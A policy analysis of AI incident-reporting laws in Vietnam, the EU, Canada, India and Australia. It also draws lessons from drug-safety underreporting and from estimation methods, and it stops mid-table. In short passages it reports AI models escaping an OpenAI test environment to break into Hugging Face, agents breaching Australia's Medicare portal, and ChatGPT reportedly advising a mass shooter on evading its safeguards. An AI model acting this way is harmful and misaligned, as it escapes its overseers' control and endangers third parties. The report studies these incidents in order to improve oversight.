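Vietnam is not in the sample, but its AI law goes further than anything the mapping found outside the EU. The English text from VGP defines a serious incident as an event in the operation of an AI system that causes or risks causing significant harm to life, health, property, human rights or several other interests. The definition therefore includes near misses.

Article 12 requires developers and providers to promptly fix, suspend or recall the system when a serious incident occurs, and to notify the authorities at the same time. Deployers and users must record the incident, promptly report it and help with the repair. All reports go through a single national portal. The law defines a developer as anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model and controls its methods, data or parameters, so the developer's duties apply to the company that built the model as well as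 the company that sells the app.

In the methotrexate case, the nurse, the clinic, the company in the capital and the developer abroad would all have to report. Each might assume another had done so. But the overlap is useful to an importing country, because the clinic must report even if the developer doesn't.

Of the four elements, Article 12 has an addressee and a trigger. Its only deadline is "promptly", and it leaves the details of reporting to government rules. The consequences come from a general article, which provides for administrative sanctions, criminal prosecution and compensation when someone breaks the law, but leaves the government to set the penalties. The law applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, but if the developer behind a local app doesn't report, the ministry in Hanoi may have no representative to penalise.

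Systems already in operation when the law took effect in March 2026 also have twelve months to comply, or eighteen if they are used in healthcare, education or finance. A medical chatbot that clinics were using in February 2026 therefore has until September 2027. The authorities can suspend such a system before its deadline if they find that it poses a risk of serious harm, but they would have to learn of the risk without a mandatory report.

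### The EU's two duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for models and another for systems. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

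Schwab and colleagues do not count Article 55 as a complete duty because it requires reporting without "undue delay" rather than within a set number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives deadlines for companies that sign it, including OpenAI. They should send a first report within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health. A company that does not sign still has the duty under Article 55, but it has to decide for itself what counts as undue delay.

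The AI Act itself sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, in Article 73. The provider must report to the authority of the member state where the incident happened, within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days in most other cases. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, kept these deadlines but directed a defined class of providers to report to the AI Office instead.

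The Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Schwab and colleagues describe Article 73 as in force. That seems formally right, because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it applies to few or no systems until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk begin to apply. Of the EU's two duties, therefore, only the one for models works today, and it has no deadline of its own.

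The Act also required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The Commission issued a draft for consultation that September. Under the draft, indirect harm includes harm caused when a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong analysis and treats a patient poorly. On that reading, the harm would still be linked to the model if a nurse copied a wrong dose onto a card. Even the final guidance would not bind the courts.

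| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Provider of a systemic-risk model to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority or the AI Office | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | Fines |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer, provider, deployer and user to the authorities, through a portal | Serious incident, including a risk of harm | "Promptly" | General sanctions, with details left to the government |
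| Korea, financial guidelines | Financial company to its supervisor | AI incident that is or may become a systemic risk | "Immediately" | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Fines of up to 1 million dollars |

Under EU medicine law, a company licensed to sell a drug in the EU must report serious suspected side effects within fifteen days even when the patient lives outside the EU, so a death in Namibia can alert regulators in Europe. None of these AI rules clearly has an equivalent. Article 73 covers systems on the EU market and requires each report to go to the authorities where the harm occurred. Article 55 does not specify where a serious incident has to happen, so the methotrexate case could arguably count if the developer learned of it. But the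 report would go to the AI Office in Brussels, and nothing in the article obliges the Office to inform the clinic's government.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity skills, the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI published an account of the incident, allowed an outside investigation and notified the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened its own investigation.

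Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in to the EU. Fischer and Presta doubt it, because the break-in killed or injured nobody and arguably caused none of the other harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that future ones may fall outside the duty. On either view, a company with a similar incident next year could argue that it did not have to report it.

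Officials in California, OpenAI's home state, said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that both use essentially California's definition, which no break-out so far has clearly met. Companies may therefore never have to report such incidents, despite the shorter deadline. There is no general federal duty to report either. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it, unless the incident also exposes personal data, matters to investors or falls under another existing rule.

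These gaps suggest that the developer's home regulator may have no information to share with an importing country. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that AI agents had broken into and the AI firms' own announcements, and it does not list mandatory reporting as a source.

The EU had a reporting law and received a notification from OpenAI, while Australia had no such law and received an email in a public inbox. The law probably helped, since it gave OpenAI a specific office to contact. But OpenAI had also made the Hugging Face incident public, and a company has less reason to delay telling a regulator about something people already know. Two cases involving one company aren't enough to show how much the law mattered.

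GovAI's first recommendation is to require developers to report near misses. GovAI also recommends that the duty cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would have removed much of the doubt about the Hugging Face case. Its other recommendations include independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements that reward companies for reporting early and candidly.

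One argument for reporting near misses is that other dangerous industries collect them systematically to find hazards before anyone is hurt, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. No widely used system does this for AI, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss anywhere in their sample. The EU's code of practice defines near misses, but a company has to consider one only if it has reason to think its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. The developer therefore has the evidence and also decides whether it is important. South Korea's financial guidelines set a lower threshold for reporting, a concern that an incident may occur, but they are voluntary.

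The main objection is that there would be too many reports. A popular chatbot probably gives some wrong medical answers every day, and most do no harm because the user knows better or checks. If each counted as a near miss, a small regulator could not read all the reports. A narrower rule would help. For example, it could cover only errors that the developer has confirmed, that recur and that could kill. The methotrexate error would qualify once the developer had reproduced it, and clinics elsewhere could be warned before another patient took the tablets.

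Companies may also hide near misses if reporting them leads to punishment. India's AI guidelines therefore propose a national incident database in which reports carry no threat of penalty. This is compatible with the fourth element, because a law can punish a company for failing to report while protecting it from punishment for what it reports. Safe harbour works best alongside a penalty for not reporting, because a company that risks nothing by keeping quiet has little need of protection.

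### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI said later that month that its abuse-detection system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that the company had banned the account. It had considered telling the Canadian police, but its test for doing so was a credible and imminent threat, and it decided the activity did not show one.

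What else OpenAI knew is still disputed. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT discussed classroom violence with the attacker and advised her on getting around its safeguards. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and in October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

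Canada is one of the eight jurisdictions where Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious AI incidents. Strickland (2026) reports in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* that the government of British Columbia is planning legal action over OpenAI's failure to notify the police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to create "a clear line to accountability", which suggests she sees no such line in current law. The federal justice minister's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others.

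Since the attack, OpenAI has told the Canadian government that it loosened its test and would now refer such an account to the police. The federal government has also introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of September. A crisis protocol might well include a call to the police, but that is not the same as a duty to report to a named authority by a set date.

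Canada had no incident-reporting law in June 2025, and most such laws would not have helped. Under a definition like the EU's, the earliest event that could have required a report was the attack itself, eight months later. In June, OpenAI had a warning about a person. A report to the police about a dangerous user has a different purpose from a report to a regulator about a faulty product, and it needs different safeguards. If developers had to pass on every violent conversation, they would expose many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. In countries where the police persecute critics of the government, the same duty could be used against those critics. An importing country would do better to write two separate duties, a narrow one to report imminent threats to life to the police and a broader one to report failures of the model, such as a chatbot helping a user plan violence.

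### Local deployers or foreign developers

Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that countries without a leading developer should concentrate on how people use AI inside their borders. He thinks the EU's attempt to regulate developers has faltered amid repeated delays, and that no international agreement can bind an American government that sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. His argument is about regulation as a whole, but it also applies to reporting. The clinic's country can inspect a hospital, fine the company in the capital or threaten a bank's licence, but it can't do any of this to a developer that has no office there.

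The mapping gives some support to this view. All its AI rules for financial services are soft law (guidance rather than statute), yet it classes 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection. Health ministries often have a similar relationship with the clinics they license or pay.

The case for putting the duty on developers is that they can see patterns across users. The clinic sees one patient's case, whereas the developer may be able to find the same wrong dose in answers to hundreds of people in a dozen countries. PM&C's review also says that developers have the greatest visibility of their models' behaviour and emerging risks. In some cases there is no deployer. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used ChatGPT directly, so a duty on Canadian hospitals, banks and schools would have produced no report. Australia's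 Medicare portal was harmed by a model it was not using.

Developers see less than this suggests, however, because they have the conversation but rarely know what happened next. To the developer, the answer about methotrexate looks like millions of others, and only the hospital sees the patient's loss of white blood cells. Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single party can observe every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were technical failures, which monitors are built to catch, so monitors probably miss a larger share of harms to patients.

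The two duties therefore collect different evidence, and medicine uses both. Health workers report what they see in patients, and manufacturers report what they hear from everywhere. The AI Act will work similarly for high-risk systems once the postponed rules apply, since Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider first and then the authorities. If the clinic's country can enforce only one duty, it should start with deployers and local companies that sell AI products, because it can check whether they comply. A duty on foreign developers is still worth writing, because naming an office and a deadline takes little work, and the experience with DeepSeek suggests that companies sometimes meet a precise demand from an authority that could not easily force them to.

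Contracts can extend a local duty further. One of Japan's procurement rules calls for companies that supply AI to the government to report incidents to the public body that bought it. A health ministry could likewise buy only from app companies that promise to report harm, and require them to get their developers to promise to pass on known errors. The company in the capital would then have a reason to ask about dosing errors before it signed. A large developer is unlikely to change its standard terms for a small customer, but several ministries buying together would have a better chance.

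Australia intends to put the duty on developers. In September 2026 its government began consulting on national rules for AI training and large data centres (PM&C, *Getting it right*, 2026). The proposals could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026). On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the safeguards would be mandatory and that a new AI safety regulator would oversee them (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). Developers of frontier models that operate in Australia would have to report incidents rapidly (Telecompaper, *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*).

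Few importing countries are in Australia's position. AI companies want to build data centres there, and PM&C's review advises the government to keep encouraging them to set up research and safety work in the country because this gives it leverage. The clinic's country has nothing similar to offer them. It would also need a different trigger for reporting, because Australia's plan responds to agents that broke into computer systems. A duty written mainly for such events could miss a model that stays within its instructions and gives a nurse the wrong dose. The clinic or the hospital has to make the first report of that kind of harm, and a duty to report helps only if somebody there connects the patient's illness with the app.

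## Reports from users and deployers, and how many are never made

A clinic nurse, a hospital doctor or a patient can report a harm to a body in their own country without the developer's help, and that body needs no power over a foreign company to receive the report. Medicine regulators also depend on this method, which is cheap and can pick up harms that nobody thought to look for. Its main weakness is that most people who could report a harm never do.

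### What a report has to contain

An *adverse-event report* is a notice to a regulator that harm followed the use of a product. The person reporting only has to suspect that the product caused the harm, because a doctor who has seen one case can rarely prove it. If regulators required proof, they would hear mainly about side effects they already knew about.

A report on a medicine is valid if it includes an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. The patient's age, sex or initials are usually enough to make them identifiable, because the regulator only needs to know that the patient exists and to recognise the case if it is reported twice. The reporter should be someone the regulator can contact with questions.

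The same four fields work for AI with some changes.

| Field | Medicine | AI | The methotrexate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Name or profession, and contact details | The same | The hospital doctor, with a telephone number |
| Who suffered harm | A patient's age, sex or initials | A person, a group or an organisation | A patient aged 54 |
| Product | Name of the medicine, and the batch number if known | Name of the app or service, with the date and time of use | The clinic's chatbot app, 3 March, about 10 a.m. |
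| Event | The reaction and when it began | The harm, and the system's answer or action | Almost no white blood cells after the app advised daily methotrexate |

The second field has to be broader than in medicine because some AI harms have no individual victim. For example, when an AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the victim was a government agency.

The product field is the hardest to fill in. The nurse sees only the app's name, so a form that required the name and version of the model would exclude most honest reports. The date and time can partly replace a batch number, because the company in the capital can use them to look for the answer in its logs, if it kept any. A photograph of the screen is better still, and a good form would request one but not require it.

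Official forms for AI incidents have fields for much more information. Sidhu and colleagues compared three of them. The European Commission's draft template includes a system's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software versions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks more about how and where people were using the system. Researchers at Georgetown University also request the developer's technical documents in their template. Companies could supply most of this information, but a user such as a nurse would have almost none of it. Sidhu and colleagues note that few researchers have worked on helping members of the public without technical knowledge to report. One idea they mention would be easy to copy. People can mark a date on the form as known, estimated or unknown, so they don't give up because they have forgotten it.

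### Learning or punishment

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, pesticides and nuclear power. They found that a system can be used to learn from failures or to hold somebody responsible for them, and that few are used for both, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. Pilots will describe their mistakes candidly to someone who cannot take away their licences, but a regulator preparing a fine needs names, evidence and the power to compel answers. A country that wants to learn from AI failures and also hold somebody responsible for them may therefore need two systems.

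Gailmard and colleagues would make reporting mandatory for the main developers and voluntary for the companies that build on the models and for ordinary users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly requires reports from drug manufacturers and accepts voluntary ones from doctors and patients.

An importing country would struggle to run mandatory reporting, for the reasons in the previous section, and would lose a great deal of information as a result. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who have a legal duty to report, submit 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database. Many of those reports presumably began as complaints from hospitals, so the information also exists outside the companies. But a country that receives only voluntary reports should expect a small fraction of what an American regulator receives.

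Voluntary reporting can work very well. The usual example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which has received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1975. The space agency NASA runs it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes names before sharing anything, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system.

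American railways copied the design, again with NASA in charge, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and that some of those left because they thought the system did little. Protection from punishment was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. They also point out that labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, hardly exist in the AI industry.

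Those doubts are about developers. An importing country most needs to hear from nurses, pharmacists, teachers and bank clerks, whose position is closer to a pilot's. They have professional standards, often a licence to lose, and usually some wish to prevent the same harm from happening again. The aviation model may therefore suit deployers better than the companies Wei and Heim had in mind.

### Names, penalties and where to send the report

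Fear of being identified is one of the main reasons people don't report, according to Wei and Heim, and it persists even when reporting is anonymous. Anonymity also prevents follow-up, because nobody can call the reporter to ask what time the nurse used the app or whether the treatment card still exists. A *confidential* system, in which the body that receives the report knows who sent it but tells nobody else, suits the clinic's case best. Anonymous reports are still worth accepting from people with more to lose, such as an employee of the app company who has seen a string of complaints.

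The nurse in the example copied a dangerous dose without checking it and might well face discipline. If a report leads straight to a disciplinary hearing, the clinic's staff will not report again. Gailmard and colleagues would give safe harbour to anyone who reports promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence. They would also reward reporting with benefits such as technical support or access to the combined data. A small clinic might value being told whether other clinics have had the same problem.

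Wei and Heim found that people tend to trust a body that has no power to punish them. They add that regulators sometimes have a reason not to invite reports, since receiving many can make them look bad. A poor country can hardly set up a new agency to receive reports, but it may already have a poison information centre or a university pharmacy department that could do so. The same body could also be the single contact point that the clinic needs, so that people don't have to work out whom to tell. The US Coast Guard runs one for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and its staff pass each report to the right agency.

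Most complaints will not reach even a good contact point. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and only 10 percent told a government agency. By analogy, most people who got a bad answer from the clinic's app would complain to the company in the capital. An importing country can require that company to pass on complaints that mention harm. That requirement may well bring in more reports than any publicity campaign for a government form.

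*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that reporting should cover everyone between the developer and the user, because developers who publish their weights cannot see what goes wrong in other people's copies. It also calls on governments to make reporting easier. An obvious way is a button in the app that automatically attaches the conversation and the time, and sends a copy of the report to the national body.

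### India's planned database

India intends to build most of this. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) propose a penalty-free national database that would take reports from companies, public bodies, regulators and individuals. Organisations that report their own failures would get confidentiality. The purpose is to find out what harms AI causes in India, because the drafting committee thought the country needed a risk framework based on its own evidence.

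The database would be *federated*, meaning that sector regulators and other authorised bodies could each keep a local database and the national one would query them all. The databases would all need to use the same fields. The design suits a large country because each regulator understands the harms in its own sector, such as dosing errors in health or wrongly refused loans in banking. It also lets a state or a sector start before the national system is ready.

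The committee recommends that companies using AI also set up complaint channels in several languages and keep them separate from the incident database. The separation protects the no-penalty promise, because a person who wants compensation is asking for someone to be held responsible. But a complaint then never reaches the database unless somebody copies it across. Given the European figures on where people complain, India could lose most of its reports this way. Requiring companies to forward the facts of each complaint, without the names, would help.

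India has not built the database yet, so there is no evidence on whether Indian nurses or borrowers would use it. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's Press Information Bureau, listed the database in February as a medium-term goal.

### The public lists of AI incidents

Volunteers and researchers have been collecting reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database grew out of work that its founder, Sean McGregor, began in 2018. It records alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a broader collection that also covers disputes over ethics and copyright. Anyone can submit a case to either, and editors review it before publication. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead scans the news automatically for reports of harm.

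The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University figures quoted by Schwab and colleagues. The OECD's monitor shows a steeper increase. Schwab and colleagues treat both increases as signs of a trend but warn that they do not give a complete picture. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI, more interest from journalists or more work by volunteers, and we cannot tell from the totals how much each contributed.

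362 incidents in a year is a tiny number for a technology that more than a billion people use. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, looked at where the reports come from. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, and just four named people had submitted about half of them. The news sites it drew on most were the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*. AIAAIC held 905 incidents, of which 47 percent concerned the United States. Only 21 incidents concerned India, which has about four times as many people.

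Later researchers using these collections found the same slant. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that the three repositories rely mostly on English-language news, court cases and regulators' documents. It found no case in which a child gave their own account, because every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. It also warns that the method favours sudden and alarming events over slow ones, such as a growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to American regulators, reports that the databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries.

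*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public database as a funnel. Somebody has to notice the harm, somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure, and the database has to record it. The losses at each stage multiply, so if, to use invented figures, people notice half of all harms, attribute a fifth of those to AI, and get a tenth of those into a database, only one harm in a hundred is recorded. The most likely to be recorded is something like an American chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media until the company apologises. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford a lawyer, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anybody having identified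 the problem.

The methotrexate case is also unlikely to appear in these databases, because it involves one patient in a small town and the nurse is the obvious suspect. An importing country that found no entries about itself would learn almost nothing about its own safety. The databases are more useful for warnings from elsewhere, because a model that has given dangerous medical answers in Ohio may also be giving them in the clinic.

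In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that companies and governments have not contributed their own incidents in the way he had hoped. He blames the law for much of this, since a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give it to that person's lawyers. He therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, such as break-ins, because officials already know how to collect these and companies object less.

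This advice is sensible in Washington, where the companies at risk of being sued have a lot of influence. It fits an importing country less well, because the large developers are not a domestic industry there and a record of harms to patients threatens fewer powerful local interests. A collection limited to security would also leave out the clinic's case, which involved no security breach.

### How much medicine misses

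*Underreporting* is the share of harmful events that are never reported. If 100 patients suffer a reaction and the regulator receives reports of only six, underreporting is 94 percent. To measure it, researchers need a better count of the harm than the reports provide. They usually examine every patient in a hospital ward or a set of medical practices for a period, then check how many of the reactions they found had been reported to the regulator.

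The best-known figure comes from Hazell and Shakir (2006), who searched for every study that estimated underreporting, regardless of method or setting, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* reports that they found 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates. The median estimate was that 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 percent. Underreporting was no lower in hospitals than in general practices.

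Doctors leave many serious drug reactions unreported. In general practice, underreporting was lower for serious reactions than for all reactions together, but in hospitals it stayed high even for serious ones. When researchers looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, median underreporting was still 85 percent.

Reporting rates vary widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a rare and often fatal drug reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and the national monitoring programme received reports of 4 percent of them, or about 27. The reaction is hard to miss, so the doctors must have known that something was seriously wrong and still not reported it. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, 72 percent of 81 patients with severe skin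 reactions had a report on file.

These figures come from different methods, and the 2006 review predates most online forms. The counts used for comparison also contain errors, since even a careful ward study misses some reactions and includes some that the drug did not cause. The 94 percent figure should therefore not be treated as a fixed rate. It is safer to conclude that voluntary reporting normally misses most of the harm, and that the share missed can differ greatly between neighbouring hospitals.

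### Reporting in countries that import their medicines

In Ghana, which imports most of its medicines, reports of adverse drug reactions rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 per million in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Britain received several hundred per million a year at about the same time. The gap is partly because people in Ghana see doctors less often and take fewer medicines, so the rates do not measure underreporting directly. Still, the almost tenfold rise in Ghana suggests that a low reporting rate in a poor country can be raised.

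*Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of Ethiopian health workers. About a third of the workers did not know how to report a reaction, and some were afraid to. On average, 42 percent said they had reported at least one in the past year. This isn't comparable with Hazell and Shakir's much worse figures, which measure the share of reactions that go unreported. A nurse who sees twenty reactions and reports one counts toward the 42 percent, even though 95 percent of those reactions went unreported. The 42 percent also relies on workers' own accounts, and people tend to remember their conduct favorably.

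Health workers in richer countries give similar reasons for not reporting. They think only serious reactions matter, they are busy, they want to be certain first, or they fear looking foolish. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked underreporting to what health workers know and believe about reporting. That link is encouraging because doctors' knowledge of reporting is easier to change than their character.

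Two of the researchers behind that review, Figueiras and Herdeiro, had tested this in northern Portugal with a trial published in 2006. Their team randomly assigned groups of doctors to receive either educational visits about reporting or no visits. The visited doctors reported at about ten times the rate of the others, though from a low base, and the effect was strongest in the first four months. In a Swedish experiment, doctors and nurses who received lottery tickets in exchange for reports sent in roughly 60 percent more than before. A ministry with little money could afford either approach, but the visits would need repeating.

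Some fields report a far larger share of incidents than medicine does. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities hear of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Bird strikes are easy to recognize, and the staff who notice them are trained and have a routine for reporting them. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other routes contribute, and air traffic staff alone supply 7 percent of the total. Reporting of chatbot harm has almost none of these advantages, though more routes could be opened.

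### Estimating what is missing

A regulator that knows roughly what share of events people report can estimate the total by dividing the number of reports by that share. Suppose the clinic's country has received 30 reports of dangerous doses from chatbots. If people report 6 percent of such events, as Hazell and Shakir's median implies, the estimate is 30 / 0.06 = 500 events.

The estimate depends heavily on the underreporting rate. The middle half of Hazell and Shakir's estimates runs from 82 to 98 percent, so 30 reports could represent anywhere from about 167 to 1,500 events. The method also assumes that all the reports are correct. If the chatbot had nothing to do with ten of them, the estimate of 500 falls to 333. A minister should therefore be told that there were probably hundreds of events, rather than given the figure of 500.

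*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of missing events without borrowing a percentage from medicine. Biologists invented it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, catch some more, and count how many of the second catch are marked. A regulator can do the same with two lists of incidents.

Say that a hospital survey has found 60 incidents, a reporting website has found 40, and 8 incidents appear on both. Of the 40 incidents on the website's list, the survey had caught 8, which is a fifth. If the survey caught a fifth of those, it probably caught about a fifth of all incidents. Its 60 incidents are then a fifth of the total, and the total is 300. The general formula multiplies the two lists and divides by the overlap:

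60 × 40 / 8 = 300

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 different incidents, so about 208 of the estimated 300 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total to about 277, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 140 to 420. Even the low end of that range is well above 92, so the regulator would know that it was missing many incidents.

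The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The public AI databases are far from independent. They draw on the same newspapers, and by May 2024 AIAAIC had submitted 25 incidents to the AI Incident Database. Both are likely to include an incident reported in the *Guardian* and to miss a wrong dose given in a small-town clinic.

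This makes the estimate too low. Suppose 300 incidents happened but only 100 made the English-language news, and both lists draw only on that news. One list catches 60 of the 100 and the other catches 40. They will share about 24 incidents, instead of the 8 expected if they drew on all 300. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, which is the number of incidents that made the news and leaves out the other 200. Adding a third list from the same newspapers would not help.

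The estimate can also come out too high. If a nurse who has reported to the ministry feels no need to report to the website as well, the overlap between the two lists shrinks. The same happens when an incident appears as a "chatbot error" on one list and an "overdose" on the other, and nobody realises that they are the same case. Recording the patient's age and the date on every report makes such matches easier to spot.

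An importing country would do best to use lists of cases from very different sources, such as hospital admissions, complaints to app companies and calls to a poison centre. No two of these are fully independent, but at least they do not draw on the same newspaper reports.

### Whether the medical rates apply to AI

Nobody has measured underreporting for AI harms the way Hazell and Shakir's studies measured it for medicines, but there are good reasons to expect it to be worse. Patients usually know that they have taken a medicine, while a person whose bank refuses a loan, or whose clinic card carries a wrong dose, may not know that a model was involved. Gailmard and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of their own proposal, since a reporting system depends on people who can tell when a reportable event has occurred. Doctors have also been taught for decades to consider whether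 a drug caused the harm, but very few have learned to ask whether someone consulted a chatbot.

Computers can keep records, which makes it easier to find other cases of harm from AI once one is reported. If the hospital doctor reports the methotrexate case, the company in the capital can search its logs for other questions about the same drug. It may find thirty clinics that got the same answer, and it can telephone them that afternoon. A medicines regulator with one report of liver damage usually can't find the other patients this way and has to wait for their doctors to report them. With good logs, one report might uncover dozens of cases, so a reporting rate of 6 percent would matter much less.

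The advantage depends on who has the logs and whether they will check them. The company in the capital may have kept none. The developer keeps its logs abroad and may have deleted the conversation by the time anyone asks. Storing conversations about people's illnesses also creates a privacy risk. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from anonymized data.

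The medical figures are thus a reason to expect underreporting, but a poor basis for calculating how many AI harms go unreported. An importing country could roughly measure its own rate at modest cost by copying the ward studies. For three months, staff at one hospital would ask every patient admitted with a suspected medication error whether anyone had used an AI tool to choose the drug or the dose. They would then check how many of those cases had been reported to the national contact point. If they found 25 cases and only 2 had been reported, underreporting at that hospital would be 92 percent. Twenty-five cases are too few for a precise figure. The true share would probably be higher, because patients will not always know whether an AI tool was used.

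## Finding a signal in few and biased reports

A contact point for AI harms will receive serious cases, trivial complaints and claims that nobody can check. Its staff have to decide which reports to investigate. Medicine regulators use a statistical method to help them make this kind of decision. The arithmetic is easy, but the method needs more reports than a small country is likely to collect on its own.

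### Reports, flags and signals

Several reports may describe the same incident. As in medicine, a signal is only a hypothesis that the reports suggest. It counts as proven only when experts have ruled out the other explanations, and many signals are never proven.

Computers search a database for products that people mention unusually often alongside a particular harm, and flag each such pair. A flag is weaker than a signal. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* stresses that a flag is only a statistical finding and does not imply that the drug caused the reaction. If five clinics reported that an app had advised daily methotrexate, a computer might flag the app. The flag would become a signal once somebody had read the five reports and found no better explanation, such as a misprinted treatment card.

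### Measuring what is out of proportion

Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a medicine, so they cannot calculate how often it harms them. *Disproportionality analysis* instead uses only the reports, comparing a harm's share of the reports on one product with its share of the reports on all others.

In this invented example, a database holds 5,200 reports about AI models. Of these, 200 are about Model X, and 12 of those describe the model encouraging self-harm. The other 5,000 reports are about other models, and 60 of them describe the same harm.

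| | Encouraging self-harm | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 (a) | 188 (b) | 200 |
| All other models | 60 (c) | 4,940 (d) | 5,000 |
| Total | 72 | 5,128 | 5,200 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

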